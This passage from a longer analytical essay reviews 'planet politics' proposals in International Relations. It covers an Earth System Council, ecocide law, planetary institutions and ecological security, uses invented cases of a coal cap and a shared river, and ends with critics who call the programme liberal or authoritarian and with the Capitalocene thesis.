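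The same book contains more modest reforms. One is a UN High Commissioner for the Biosphere, with a diplomatic role like that of the High Commissioner for Refugees. Another would replace "permanent sovereignty over natural resources", a legal principle that gives states wide freedom to exploit the resources in their territory. States would keep the right to control or nationalise foreign investments, which was the principle's anti-colonial purpose, but would no longer be free to destroy ecosystems. Governments that fought for the principle after independence may not trust this distinction.

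Burke and Fishel's *The Ecology Politic* (2025) supplies the theory behind these proposals. They trace the crisis to the modern state, with its ties to capitalism and its colonial history of extraction, and to the old idea of the political community as a human body, the "body politic". They argue that international law enacts a "sovereign ban of nature", taking other living things for human use and denying them legal and political standing. Their alternative is a polity whose basic purpose is to protect ecosystems. In their review of the book, Sarkhel and Sahana (2026) admire this refusal to settle for small reforms, but find that the argument about the Earth System Council risks abstraction. They excuse this because they think the crisis demands new political forms. That is a reasonable defence of a work of theory, but a council that would give orders to states needs settled procedures.

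### Speaking for rivers and forests

If an ecosystem had a vote, someone would have to judge what was good for it. Its basic needs can be identified, since biologists know, for instance, that salmon need cold water with plenty of oxygen. Conflicts within nature are harder to settle. Rangers may have to shoot deer to save a young forest, and a proxy for the region would have to decide how many deer to kill for the sake of the trees. Ecologists can predict the results of each option, but the proxy would still have to judge which result was better.

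Some countries have tried versions of this on a smaller scale through "rights of nature" laws. Grist's *The vision* counts Ecuador's 2008 constitution among the movement's biggest victories. Ecuador's constitutional court relied on it in 2021 to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. The constitution remains in force because voters refused in November 2025 to call an assembly to rewrite it. In New Zealand, a 2017 law made the Whanganui River a legal person. Two people act as its "human face", one nominated by the government and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

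Legal rights mostly help nature after someone has threatened or done harm, when a guardian can go to court. Anton Rüpke, the first chair of a party called the Planetary Democrats, told Grist that natural entities should also have representatives when legislators make the rules. This is closer to what Burke and Fishel want. Existing rights-of-nature laws, though, depend on ordinary governments, which can undo them. Voters in Orange County, Florida, gave their waterways legal rights in 2020, but the state legislature had already forbidden local governments to do so, and a judge dismissed the first lawsuit. Noema's *Giving Trees A Vote* uses Florida to show how easily such laws can be overturned. In the same article, the philosopher Jonathon Keats calls them a "technological fix" because they treat the symptoms of a deeper problem.

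### Crimes against biodiversity

Burke and colleagues also proposed a new category in criminal law, "crimes against biodiversity", for avoidable activities that do grave harm to species and ecosystems. Their example was the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, after which bottlenose dolphins sickened and died in unusual numbers. They compared these crimes to genocide, suggesting that a community of dolphins might be analogous in law to a nation or an ethnic group.

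They hoped the new category would avoid the need to prove intent, which they saw as an obstacle to prosecuting people for the deaths of individual animals. But they mention this only in a parenthesis, and it conflicts with the comparison with genocide. To convict someone of genocide, a court must find that they meant to destroy a group as such, and BP did not drill in the Gulf to kill dolphins. A crime that needs no intent looks more like an offence under ordinary pollution law, which many countries use to punish companies for spills regardless of intent, usually with fines.

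Campaigners want to make "ecocide" an international crime. In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the campaign group Stop Ecocide International drafted a definition with two main parts. First, a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew their act was substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that was either widespread or long-term, but not that they wanted to cause it. Second, the act must have been either unlawful or "wanton", meaning that the accused recklessly disregarded damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits.

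Celermajer and colleagues would delete the second part. They object that much destruction is legal where it happens, and that weighing damage against benefits makes nature's protection depend on human interests. The point about legality is overstated, because an act need meet only one of the two conditions, and a lawful act can still be wanton. They also do not address the consequences of deleting both conditions. An official who knowingly approved a large dam could be guilty of ecocide however many people it supplied with water, and judges would take over some very large development decisions from governments.

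As of late 2026, ecocide is not an international crime. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed in September 2024 that the International Criminal Court should be able to try it, but the court can still try only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Adding ecocide would take a two-thirds vote of the court's members if they could not reach consensus, and the change would apply only to members that accepted it. China, India, the United States, Russia and Indonesia are not members. The court tries only individuals, so it could not convict a company or a state.

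Europe has gone further. Belgium made ecocide a crime in its new penal code in 2024. A European Union law of the same year gave member states until May 2026 to provide heavier penalties for environmental offences comparable to ecocide. Unlike the international proposals, these laws are backed by police and courts, but they still depend on states to enforce them.

### Planetary subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that the smallest unit able to do a job properly should do it. It is familiar from Catholic social teaching and European Union law. Blake and Gilman add that for some jobs that unit is the planet. In *Children of a Modest Star* (2024) they divide government into three levels. Planetary institutions would keep the Earth habitable for humans and other species. National governments would handle economic development and redistribution, and local governments would adapt the resulting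 policies to local conditions and preferences.

Blake and Gilman want separate planetary bodies for climate, pandemics, biodiversity and so on, each with a narrow task, rather than a world government. The idea draws heavily on David Mitrany, who argued in the 1940s that international cooperation should grow out of agencies with specific functions. Unlike present UN agencies, the new bodies would not answer to member states. Experts would be central to decisions and accountable to what Blake and Gilman call new forms of democratic publics. Scientists would represent the needs of other species, alongside people with the imagination to speak for those species' inner lives.

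Blake and Gilman sketch two of these bodies. The Planetary Atmospheric Steward would combine the knowledge of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, with the power to enforce limits. The Planetary Pandemic Agency would have powers of compulsion, unlike the WHO, which can only advise. Blake and Gilman leave open who would appoint the members, how they would be appointed, and what the voting rules would be. They present the sketches as provocations rather than finished plans.

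Governments are far from accepting anything like the Pandemic Agency. In May 2025, after a pandemic that killed millions, WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that explicitly gives the organisation no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

### The H-Diplo exchange

*Roundtable XXVI-24* (Sluga, Dalby and colleagues, 2025), published in February 2025 on H-Diplo, an online network for the study of diplomacy, reviewed Blake and Gilman's design. The three reviewers were Dalby and Fishel, who both co-wrote the manifesto, and Sabine Selchow of the European University Institute. Fishel found the Steward and the Pandemic Agency complementary to her own work with Burke, but wanted more attention to Indigenous traditions. Blake and Gilman agreed, and cited the arrangements for the Whanganui River as a compromise that seems to work, though it gives Māori communities less than they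 had asked for.

Dalby thought that the territorial state had "snuck into" the book through the idea of scale. Local, national and planetary government suggest smaller territories nested inside larger ones, with the nation-state in the middle. But some problems don't depend on the size of a territory. Airlines need common safety rules wherever they fly, and two similar wetlands need similar care even if they are on different continents. Habitats also move as the climate changes, so any fixed boundary, including that of one of Burke and Fishel's ecoregions, can end up around the wrong place. Dalby warned that neither the Steward nor the Pandemic Agency could be effective without confronting sovereignty, since any government could still claim the final say in its own territory.

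Blake and Gilman accepted the observation but defended the choice. They replied that people live in particular places, and they doubted that institutions without a territory could exercise much authority. Dalby had also worried about local tyrants and about property developers who build on small but crucial habitats along migration routes. Blake and Gilman answered that a local government which failed to protect habitability would lose its authority to a larger one. But whoever decided that it had failed would hold much of what we normally call sovereignty. The European Union has had this problem for decades, with its own court and Germany's constitutional court each claiming the final say on how far the Union's powers extend.

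Selchow objected to rule by experts. She quoted the book's description of itself as an "unapologetic call for empowering technocracy", and noted how much it relies on precise measurement of the planet to set limits on what people may do. In her view, climate change is a product of modern institutions and their success, so more institutions of the same kind may reproduce the problem. She wanted a new way of describing the world before new agencies were created to run it. Blake and Gilman answered that they preferred "practicality rather than purity", and that decades of academic critique had not reduced emissions.

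They have a point, since a new vocabulary would not close any power stations. But the reply does not address the narrower worry about experts. Scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide goes with a given amount of warming, but that estimate does not determine how much of the remaining emissions Indonesia should have and how much Germany should have, which governments have fought over at climate summits. The Steward would presumably have to decide, since national governments redistribute only among their own citizens, and its scientific expertise would not settle the question.

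Selchow also pointed to the questions that Blake and Gilman list at the end of their book without answering. One is how planetary institutions would pay for themselves. Another came from a friend who kept asking, "Where are the guns?" Blake and Gilman deserve credit for printing it, but they do not return to it in their roundtable reply.

### An illustration: capping coal

An invented case illustrates how the procedures differ. Suppose 150 states want to halve the world's coal burning by 2035. One country, Norland, burns a fifth of the world's coal, mines most of it at home and refuses to cut back.

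Norland's objection to the text prevents agreement under the UN climate convention, so the cap does not become law. The 150 states can adopt their own treaty through the General Assembly, but it does not bind Norland. If they burn less coal, the world price may fall, and Norland's industry may use more.

The Earth System Council would get further, because Norland cannot block a vote there. Suppose the Council approves the cap by 18 votes to 7, and Norland ignores the resolution even though it is legally bound by it. The Council has no sanctions, so it refers the case to the Security Council. If Norland has a permanent seat there, it vetoes any action and the process ends. Otherwise, it needs another country with a permanent seat to use its veto, and one that burns a lot of coal has an obvious reason to help. The binding resolution would still have some value, because Norland's own courts,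 investors and trading partners could use it.

Under the Steward, experts set the global cap and Norland's share of it without a vote by states, and Norland's government decides how to meet that share. If the government refuses to meet it, the Steward can publish the breach, but going further raises the question of whether it can use armed force. Norland could also have stopped the process years earlier by never accepting the Steward's authority.

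Outside these procedures, Norland's trading partners can tax its exports according to the carbon emitted in making them, as the European Union has begun to do with imported steel, cement and some other goods.

### Protection without a planetary sovereign

The political theorist Ari-Elmeri Hyvönen asks how politics can protect life without creating a planetary sovereign, a single authority with the final say over everyone. This is hard for both designs because an authority strong enough to overrule Norland could overrule anyone. Since nearly everything people do affects the biosphere, its task would set no obvious limit on its power. This is one reason critics charge that planet politics has authoritarian tendencies. Waltz's older warning that states would fight to control any agency strong enough to manage the world also applies.

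Burke and Fishel avoid a planetary sovereign by giving their Council no means of enforcement, so it cannot make Norland comply. Blake and Gilman avoid one by dividing power among bodies with narrow tasks, but those tasks overlap. A large dam can replace coal and also wipe out the fish in a river, so the climate body might approve it while the biodiversity body forbids it. If a higher authority settles the dispute, that authority starts to look like a planetary sovereign. Otherwise, the two bodies bargain with each other much as governments do now.

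Other governments can tax Norland's exports without a planetary sovereign, because each acts under its own laws and at its own border. But the protection is only as strong as those governments want it to be. Norland would pay more to sell its steel abroad, and might accept that cost to keep using cheap coal.

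## What security means when the biosphere is at risk

What governments will pay to protect depends partly on what they regard as a security problem, and a growing number regard climate change as one. The UN Security Council first debated it in 2007 and held its seventh debate in September 2021. That December, Russia vetoed a resolution that would have given the Council a formal role. McDonald (2022) notes in *Climate Change and Ecological Security* that the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Germany and New Zealand have also made national plans.

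Matt McDonald, an IR scholar at the University of Queensland, compares climate security policies by asking whose security they protect, from what, through which actors and by what means. In a national security policy, the thing protected, which IR scholars call the "referent object", is the state. The threat is conflict, or people who arrive at the border after fleeing drought and flood. The government and its armed forces protect the state, mostly by adapting to a warmer climate rather than by preventing warming. McDonald (2017), in *Ecological Security*, takes a 2003 report for the Pentagon as the starkest case. It suggested that fairly self-sufficient countries such as the United States might strengthen their borders to keep out people uprooted by an abrupt change in climate, treating the main victims as the threat.

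McDonald conceded in 2022 that such fears are largely overstated, because most states with climate security plans also lead in cutting emissions. This argument became less reassuring when the United States, one of the examples, left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026.

Diplomats often speak of international security, which means protecting order among states, or of human security, which means protecting people's lives and livelihoods. Some scholars would rather keep the word "security" out of environmental policy. The Copenhagen School, a group of theorists that includes Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, warned that calling something a security threat can license emergency measures and suspend ordinary politics. McDonald replies, in RUSI's *Climate Change and Security*, that states and the UN justify their existence by promising security, so how they define it matters a great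 deal. That is a fair reason to argue over the word, but armies and border forces already have budgets under the old definition, and a better definition will not redirect that money by itself.

### What to protect, and from what

Simon Dalby, a geographer who co-wrote the manifesto, argues that the danger comes from the rich and powerful parts of humanity, which now produce the environment that security planners usually treat as a backdrop. They do so through what they build, burn and invest in. Theory, Culture & Society's *Simon Dalby on Anthropocene Formations* gives the Fukushima nuclear meltdowns and plans to geoengineer the climate as examples of the resulting insecurity.

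Environmental policy has mostly tried to protect a fairly stable nature from development, but Dalby thinks no stable nature is left, only different possible futures with different dangers. In a passage from *Anthropocene Geopolitics* (2020) that appears in Exploring Geopolitics' *Introducing Simon Dalby*, he describes the politics of security as a choice among disasters. On this view, a decision about power stations or pipelines may do more for a country's safety than a decision about tanks. Lövbrand and Mobjörk (2021) observe in *Anthropocene (In)securities* that wealthy people now push environmental harm onto distant places and later generations so routinely that they seldom answer for it. Dalby's argument is less helpful to a poor country, which does little to shape the environment it has to live in and has no say over the decisions that matter most.

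Anthony Burke focuses on what people owe each other. Cosmopolitanism is the view that moral obligations reach across borders. Burke's "security cosmopolitanism", introduced in 2013, holds that every state, community and person has an equal right to security. It also includes a commitment to repair and preserve ecosystems. Burke traces the worst dangers to systems more than to enemies, as the manifesto does.

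Burke, Katrina Lee-Koo and McDonald turned this into three principles in a 2014 book. According to E-IR's review, *Ethics and Global Security*, two of them extend moral responsibility across space and time. The third is a "Global Categorical Imperative of Security", named after Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. It requires a government to act as if both the principle behind its policy and the policy's consequences would become global and last into the future. A state that wants to shut out climate refugees would have to imagine every other state doing the same, which would leave the refugees with nowhere to go.

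The book also calls this approach a "strategic necessity", because nobody can be secure unless everyone is. That claim is doubtful as a description of the world, since Norway has been safe for decades while eastern Congo has not, but the moral principle doesn't depend on it. A harder problem, which Burke acknowledges, is assigning responsibility for harm caused by anonymous systems. Burke wants researchers to map those systems and to ask the affected communities how they experience insecurity.

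McDonald co-wrote that book but later went further, making the ecosystem itself the referent object. Ecological security means the resilience of ecosystems, their capacity to sustain life and keep their structure and functions through disturbance and change. A forest is resilient, for example, if it grows back as forest after a fire rather than turning into scrub. The duty to protect ecosystems falls on anyone who can cause or prevent harm, in proportion to that capacity, so rich states and large companies carry most of it. McDonald puts cutting emissions first and gives adaptation a smaller role. He does not rule out geoengineering, but he worries that its supporters often want to keep burning fossil fuels.

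McDonald's argument is mainly moral. McDonald finds it hard to justify a policy concerned only with people alive now, and believes that a focus on ecosystems will direct attention to the most vulnerable "across time, space and species". The link between ecosystems and vulnerable people is weaker than this suggests. Governments have often created national parks by evicting the people who lived there, and some of those parks are in good ecological condition. McDonald would certainly object to the evictions, but because the people were vulnerable rather than because of any harm to the ecosystem.

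An ecosystem can also keep functioning after losing a species. Audra Mitchell, who also co-wrote the manifesto, argued in the 2017 article "Is IR Going Extinct?" that extinction is a different kind of harm from a large number of deaths. IR has always been preoccupied with survival, yet its scholars have tended to think of extinction as death on the largest scale. Simangan (2023), in *How should IR deal with the “end of the world”?*, explains that for Mitchell extinction destroys a whole form of life, with its own body, senses, relations to other beings, and way of altering its surroundings to survive over time.

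Mitchell thinks that counting lost species misses much of what disappears in an extinction. If a flood kills a million salmon, the survivors breed, and the river may be full again within a few years. But when the last two salmon die, there will never be another, and the bears and people who lived on them lose a relationship that may have lasted thousands of years. Theriault and Mitchell (2020) complain in *Extinction* that popular writing about climate apocalypse leaves out who is dying, and who is making the Earth uninhabitable for whom. Mitchell differs from Nathan Sears, another IR scholar of existential threats, who keeps humanity as the thing to be protected.

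### A drying river

An invented case makes these ideas easier to compare. The river Sarn rises in Tesk, flows into Orra and ends in a delta on Orra's coast. The two countries have fought two wars. Warming has cut the river's flow from 40 cubic kilometres a year to 30. Tesk takes 12 and Orra takes 15, nearly all of it for irrigation, which leaves 3 for the delta. Hydrologists think the delta needs 6 to keep the sea out. A species of sturgeon lives only in the Sarn, and Tesk is building a dam that would replace its coal power but cut the fish off from their spawning grounds.

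Real disputes have some of these features. In April 2025, after an attack in Kashmir, India suspended its participation in the Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan. Egypt has long described Ethiopia's dam on the Blue Nile as an existential threat.

None of the four authors has written about the Sarn, so the last four rows of the table are inferences from their principles.

| Approach | What to protect | From what | By whom | First step |
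|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orra's security ministry | Orra's territory and water supply | Tesk's dam, and unrest among ruined farmers | The ministry and the army | Drill wells, store grain and plan how to disable the dam |
| Dalby | People who must live with an altered river | Fossil fuels and construction, much of it outside the basin | Governments and investors who decide what to build | Cut emissions, and plan farms for a smaller river |
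| Burke | Everyone in the basin equally, now and later, along with its ecosystems | The combined effects of warming, irrigation and rivalry | Both governments, with international bodies | Agree on drought rules that either country could accept if it were downstream |
| McDonald | The river's capacity to sustain life | Loss of flow and further warming | Those with most capacity, including distant emitters | Set aside 6 cubic kilometres for the delta |
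| Mitchell | The sturgeon and its relations with other beings | The dam and the loss of spawning grounds | Everyone whose choices affect the fish | Keep the spawning grounds open |

The ministry's plan makes sense for Orra alone. But if Tesk hears of it, Tesk will guard the dam and try to fill it quickly, and Orra's new wells may draw down the groundwater that feeds the river. Both countries could end up with less water and a greater risk of war.

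Dalby would point out that nothing Tesk and Orra do to each other will bring back the missing 10 cubic kilometres of water, because the causes lie mostly in richer economies. That is probably right, but cutting emissions would take decades to help the river, and Orra's farmers need water next summer. The dam also poses a problem for Dalby's approach, since it would reduce coal use but remake the river for the benefit of whoever owns the turbines.

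Burke's imperative deals better with the dispute between the two governments. If every upstream country filled its reservoirs in dry years, the countries downstream would go without water, so Tesk should fill the dam slowly and in wet years. A general right to bomb a neighbour's dams would be just as bad, which rules out Orra's plan. But the imperative does not settle how to divide the water. Tesk could propose equal shares per person, Orra could propose shares based on past use, and either could sincerely want its principle to apply everywhere.

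McDonald would set aside the delta's 6 cubic kilometres of water before the two countries divided the rest, leaving them 24 to share instead of the 27 they use now. Burke also wants to preserve ecosystems but doesn't give them this priority, and would have to weigh the delta's needs against the farmers'.

McDonald and Mitchell disagree most sharply about the sturgeon. If carp replaced it and the delta still supported birds, reeds and fishing villages, the ecosystem would have proved resilient by McDonald's standard, but Mitchell would still consider the loss complete. Breeding sturgeon in a hatchery would do little to remedy that loss, because a fish in a tank has lost most of the relations that made it the animal it was.

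### Water for people and water for the river

Environmental policy has faced this conflict since the first major UN conference on the environment, in Stockholm in 1972. Lövbrand and Mobjörk recall that Indira Gandhi, then India's prime minister, asked how anyone could talk about clean rivers to people in villages and slums when their own lives were contaminated at the source. A farmer in Orra could ask something similar about the delta.

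In his 2022 article, McDonald acknowledges that it is hard to decide which ecosystems deserve attention, to know when one is fundamentally compromised, and to weigh future generations and other beings against people alive today. In his 2017 essay, he proposes handling such questions with a commitment to "dialogue, reflexivity and humility". He argues that ecosystems are too complicated for detailed rules, so general principles have to be reconciled with local knowledge and values, and the people who apply them should keep checking that ecological security has not become a repressive or misanthropic orthodoxy. He adds that other kinds of security policy have similar difficulties, since defence planners also have to guess where future threats will come from.

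The conflict over water in the Sarn basin is smaller than it looks. If 20 million people live there and each uses 100 litres a day at home, they need about 0.7 cubic kilometres a year. The basin has enough water for this and for the delta. The missing 3 cubic kilometres would have to come from irrigation, and McDonald's rule that duty follows capacity suggests cutting water to large export farms before smallholders. South Africa's 1998 water law works in a broadly similar way, reserving water for basic human needs and for rivers before the government allocates any to farms and industry.

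A severe drought is a harder case. If the flow fell to 15 cubic kilometres, the delta's 6 would leave 9 for people, a third of what they use now, and some of them would go hungry. Dialogue might help them find a compromise, but it wouldn't decide whether a harvest or a marsh should be given up first, and Tesk would negotiate while controlling the water. McDonald's comparison with defence planners fails here. They may be uncertain about threats, but they have a clear rule for setting priorities, which is to put their own citizens first, and ecological security has no equivalent. Burke's equal right to security would at least set a minimum for every person in the basin, whichever country they live in. Mitchell's account explains why losing the sturgeon would be terrible, but it offers no way to compare that loss with a famine.

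An elected proxy for the delta, of the kind that Burke and Fishel propose, would face the same choice.

### Protecting humanity from itself

All four approaches trace the danger to human activity, which makes it hard to say who is protecting whom. Scott Hamilton calls this the "Paradox of the Anthropocene". *Securing ourselves from ourselves?* (Hamilton 2017) approaches it through "ontological security", people's confidence that they know who they are and that life will go on in a recognisable way. Drawing on Jef Huysmans, Hamilton argues that people manage the fear of death by attaching it to particular dangers they can guard against, such as the devil, criminals or rival states. In the Anthropocene, humanity itself becomes the great uncertainty. There is no outside enemy to guard against, and people today have to protect future generations from what people today are doing.

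Many writers respond with the idea that humans are "entangled" with the rest of nature. Burke and colleagues wrote in the manifesto that "security comes from being more connected, not less", and that outsiders are already so connected to us that it makes little sense to speak of inside and outside.

Hamilton thinks talk of entanglement only disguises the problem. The term comes from quantum physics, where two entangled particles cannot be described separately. But the science behind the Anthropocene depends on separating things. Geologists divide time into distinct units, and the planetary boundaries framework distinguishes safe from unsafe conditions. Hamilton argues that if humans and nature were truly entangled in the physicists' sense, nobody could detect such boundaries. He also objects on moral grounds that if we are entangled with everything, we are as entangled with death and destruction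 as with care, so entanglement cannot be the reason we should look after the planet.

The argument from physics is the weaker of the two because most people who write about entanglement use the word as a metaphor, as Hamilton acknowledges. The moral objection is a good one and does not depend on physics. For example, we cannot infer how a tapeworm ought to behave from the fact that it is entangled with its host.

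Hamilton's own answer is "dis-entanglement", the idea that humans are part of nature but can stand back from it far enough to judge what they are doing. He argues that responsibility comes from this capacity and from the social and political life in which people exercise it. He also takes from Mitchell the idea of "cosmopolitics", an openness to the many different beings our choices affect. On this view, Tesk's water minister has a responsibility to the sturgeon because the minister can decide how the dam operates and the fish cannot.

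This explains where the duty comes from but leaves the paradox largely in place. The paradox is less puzzling if we stop treating humanity as a single self. Orra's farmers need protection from other people, namely distant emitters and Tesk's engineers, and protecting some people from others is a familiar task for security policy. Dalby's emphasis on the rich and powerful fits this reading, but the manifesto he co-wrote fits it badly because it says "we need not focus on who is responsible". Simangan objects that the people least able to adapt are in that position because of those most responsible.

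The rest of the paradox concerns future generations, who cannot threaten retaliation, sign a treaty or vote against a government that harms them. The usual ways of protecting one group from another therefore do not work for them.

### Survival, meaning and stewardship

Dahlia Simangan, an IR scholar at Hiroshima University, is more concerned with how people react to the feeling behind the paradox than with settling it. The article starts from a 2020 report in which the UN Development Programme asked what humanity should do with "this new age". In the same report, the programme adjusted its human development index for carbon emissions and consumption. More than 50 countries dropped out of the top group, as Simangan points out in a shorter version of the article, so many of the lives that the index had counted as successes depended on putting heavy pressure on the planet.

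Simangan borrows three kinds of anxiety from the theologian Paul Tillich, whose work the IR scholar Bahar Rumelili had already applied to international politics. One of them, physical anxiety, is about survival. Governments tend to turn it into fear of a particular threat and respond with emergency measures designed to save humans. Simangan infers that IR should pay attention to everything besides humans that would disappear, and should accept that some of the structures it studies may have to go. Following Mitchell, Simangan also describes extinction as a possible opening to other worlds and future forms of life.

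Spiritual anxiety is about meaning, and in particular about who the "human" in the Anthropocene is supposed to be. Simangan argues that talk of humanity in general hides the history of colonialism and spreads the blame too evenly. *I am uncertain, but We are not* (Hamilton 2019) examines this planetary "We", and Simangan draws on it to suggest that people who do not feel included may turn to nationalism or nativism. IR should therefore study the agency of non-human nature and listen to the societies that empires exploited, without forcing them all into one identity.

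Moral anxiety is the guilt that makes people want to become stewards of the planet. Simangan thinks it can lead to hubris, especially in plans to re-engineer the climate, and cites Frank Biermann and Ina Möller's finding that developing countries were underrepresented in discussions of such plans. This implies that IR scholars should study how people can exercise power with nature instead of over it, and be humble about proposed solutions.

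The suggestion about nationalism is speculative. Simangan introduces it with "it could be", and nationalist parties have many other sources of support, including anger about immigration and wages. Simangan also admits that existentialism, the philosophy behind the three anxieties, can encourage fatalism or obscure the fact that some people are much more responsible than others. The hope of other worlds after extinction seems to risk encouraging fatalism, because recovery from earlier mass extinctions took millions of years, far too long to help a fishing village in Orra's delta.

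Humility is easier to put into practice. Along the Sarn, it might mean building a dam with gates large enough to let the old floods through, and leaving the delta more than 6 cubic kilometres of water in case the hydrologists are wrong.

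## Critics who find planet politics too liberal, too universal or too Western

Chandler, of the University of Westminster, and Erika Cudworth and Stephen Hobden, of the University of East London, saw no such humility in the manifesto. They accepted that the ecological crisis was real and that IR was badly equipped for it. But they thought Burke, Fishel, Mitchell, Dalby and Levine had announced the end of the discipline and then proposed its most familiar tools: treaties, international criminal law and a council modelled on the Security Council. They called the programme authoritarian and "deeply depoliticising", meaning that it treats matters people ought to argue about as settled.

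"Defending Planet Politics" (Levine, Fishel and colleagues, 2017) is a reply to the critique by the same five people who wrote the manifesto. It appeared online in December 2017 and in print the following year, directly after the critique, in the journal that had published the manifesto. The dispute is partly about the manifesto's wording, which anyone can check, and partly about whether international law can restrain powerful states and companies at all.

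### Cosmopolitanism for the planet

In the 1990s political theorists such as David Held, Daniele Archibugi and Mary Kaldor argued that democracy had to extend across borders, as markets and wars already did. They wanted stronger international courts, a reformed UN and, in some versions, an assembly elected by the people of the world. In the same years Western governments began to justify wars on humanitarian grounds, and Tony Blair became the best-known advocate of such wars. Chandler and colleagues do not distinguish between the theory and the wars, and conclude that Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya discredited both. They regard planet politics as the same project with "planetary" in place of "global", and environmental crimes in place of human rights abuses.

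The institutions proposed in the manifesto do resemble liberal ones. Burke and colleagues wanted to extend international human rights law to ecosystems and to let a council decide by majority vote, and Burke's theory of security has "cosmopolitanism" in its name. Levine and colleagues nonetheless dismiss as erroneous the idea that they have an "occult liberal-imperialist agenda". The manifesto gives them some support, since it rejects "liberal benevolence" and describes today's global governance as elitist. But many liberals in the 1990s also criticised the institutions they hoped to reform, so this does little to settle the question.

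A better defence is that the comparison with the wars fails. The manifesto does not call for armed force, and the Earth System Council that Burke and Fishel later designed cannot impose sanctions. Held and Kaldor both opposed the invasion of Iraq, so its failure is poor evidence against their ideas about courts and assemblies. Chandler and colleagues fear that a majority on the Council could lend respectability to a "coalition of the willing", the phrase the United States used for its allies in 2003. A government could use a Council resolution as a pretext for war, but governments have found other pretexts without such a body. The cosmopolitan label is accurate, but it is a weaker criticism than Chandler and colleagues suppose.

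### Law for weak states and strong ones

Chandler and colleagues' second charge is more serious. They point out that realists and Marxists, who agree on little else, both doubt that international law binds powerful states when important interests such as energy are at stake. They predict that under capitalism the proposed laws would either fail or, if they worked, selectively reinforce existing power. They consider the conventions against chemical and biological weapons, the manifesto's model for a ban on coal, a discouraging precedent because they banned the poor man's weapons of mass destruction, so states with nuclear arsenals gave up much less.

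The prediction that new law will be either useless or unjust is hard to refute because it covers most possible outcomes. The record of the International Criminal Court does give it some support. In its first two decades, the court convicted only Africans. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited the following year.

The ban on coal is less open to selective use than Chandler and colleagues suggest. The biggest users include China, India and the United States, and a ban that spared them would hardly reduce emissions, so it would fail before it could become an instrument of domination. Smuggling would be a minor problem compared with governments that openly refused to stop burning coal. Chandler and colleagues compare coal with illegal drugs, which people trade in huge quantities despite the treaties against them,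 but coal use is harder to hide. A large coal-fired power station has a tall chimney and burns roughly three million tonnes of coal a year, delivered by train or ship.

Chandler and colleagues quote a June 2016 article in which Burke and Fishel explained that, for "crimes against biodiversity", prosecutors would need to show only a strong link between an activity and the destruction of biodiversity. That standard could cover a great many farmers, ministers and company directors. Prosecutors would have to choose among them, and could reach a forestry minister in a small country much more easily than the head of an oil company in Texas.

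Levine and colleagues reply that reform of international environmental law remains "one important line of change" among several. They also acknowledge in the manifesto that new law cannot replace action by states, markets and communities. This answers the accusation that they rely entirely on law, but not the worry about who would be prosecuted. It also doesn't address the critics' best evidence, the manifesto's scornful treatment of India's request for "equitable carbon space", which Chandler and colleagues cite as a sign of how the new law would treat poorer countries. Burke and Fishel's 2020 coal treaty partly remedies this by including a fund for developing countries, which suggests that the criticism was fair when Chandler and colleagues made it.

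### "Who is responsible"

Chandler and colleagues were most surprised by the manifesto's statement that "we need not focus on who is responsible", but that we do need to adapt to the world we have created. They compare this to collecting the water pouring through a roof without mending the hole. They add that the manifesto does not consider global inequality, which they call a significant oversight.

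That last claim is wrong. Burke and colleagues begin by describing a world burdened by extreme poverty and inequality, in which communities from the Niger Delta to Bangladesh live in "sacrifice zones" ruined by drilling, mining, pollution and flooding. Later they acknowledge that differences in power, consumption and responsibility divide the world, accuse the global rich of trying to insulate themselves from warming that the poor suffer, and call for a fight against "fossil fuel capitalism". They also mention that some people prefer to call the Anthropocene the "Eurocene" or the "Manthropocene".

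Chandler and colleagues also misread the manifesto's praise for a paradigm that would keep the Earth system "in a resilient and accommodating state". They object that calls for people to become resilient teach them to put up with whatever capitalism does to them, but the sentence they quote does not ask people to be resilient or accommodating.

Still, the line about responsibility contradicts the passages about inequality. Read charitably, it means that people will have to adapt to higher seas whoever caused them. That is true of the engineering, but the dispute over who should pay for sea walls in Bangladesh is largely about who is responsible. The manifesto's proposals are closer to that careless line than to the passages about inequality. Its 2016 proposal for a Coal Convention, for example, made no provision for countries that have burned little coal so far. The charge is therefore wrong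 about how Burke and colleagues described the world but right about their proposals.

Emissions data support the critics' objection that "humanity", though accurate as the name of the species, is a poor description of who changed the climate. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated in 2022 that the richest tenth of the world's people produced 48 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, while the poorest half produced only 12 per cent.

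### The Capitalocene

Chandler and colleagues prefer the word "Capitalocene" because they attribute the damage to a subset of people living under a particular form of social organisation. They see no end to the ecological crisis while capitalism lasts. The two best-known versions of the thesis come from Andreas Malm, a Swedish human ecologist, and Jason Moore, an American historical sociologist, who disagree by more than three centuries about when the damage began.

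In *Fossil Capital* (2016), Malm argues that British cotton mill owners switched from water wheels to steam engines around 1830 even though water was still plentiful and often cheaper. Water-powered mills had to be built in river valleys, where workers were scarce. Coal could be transported, so steam let owners build in towns where there were more workers, run their machines at any hour and replace people who went on strike. On this account, the economy became dependent on fossil fuels because they gave one class more control over another.

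Moore's *Anthropocene, Capitalocene & the Flight from World History* begins in 1492. His central idea is "Cheap Nature", by which European empires obtained food, labour, energy and raw materials at far below their full cost. His main examples are silver mines in Peru and sugar plantations in Brazil. Empires kept these things cheap by force and by counting most human beings, including the enslaved and the colonised, as part of nature and therefore available for use. Moore thinks Descartes's division between thinking things and physical things suited this arrangement because it separated the managers who think from the bodies that work. The manifesto also blames Descartes for dividing people from nature, but Moore would add that planetary management descends from the same idea.

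Moore supports the early date with a dip in atmospheric carbon dioxide that the scientists Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin call the Orbis Spike. Conquest and disease killed so many people in the Americas that forests grew back over their fields and drew carbon out of the air. This is good evidence that empire could alter the atmosphere, but carbon dioxide fell then, whereas it is rising now. More than four fifths of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since 1950, so neither 1492 nor 1830 explains most of them without a long additional account of cars, cement and electricity.

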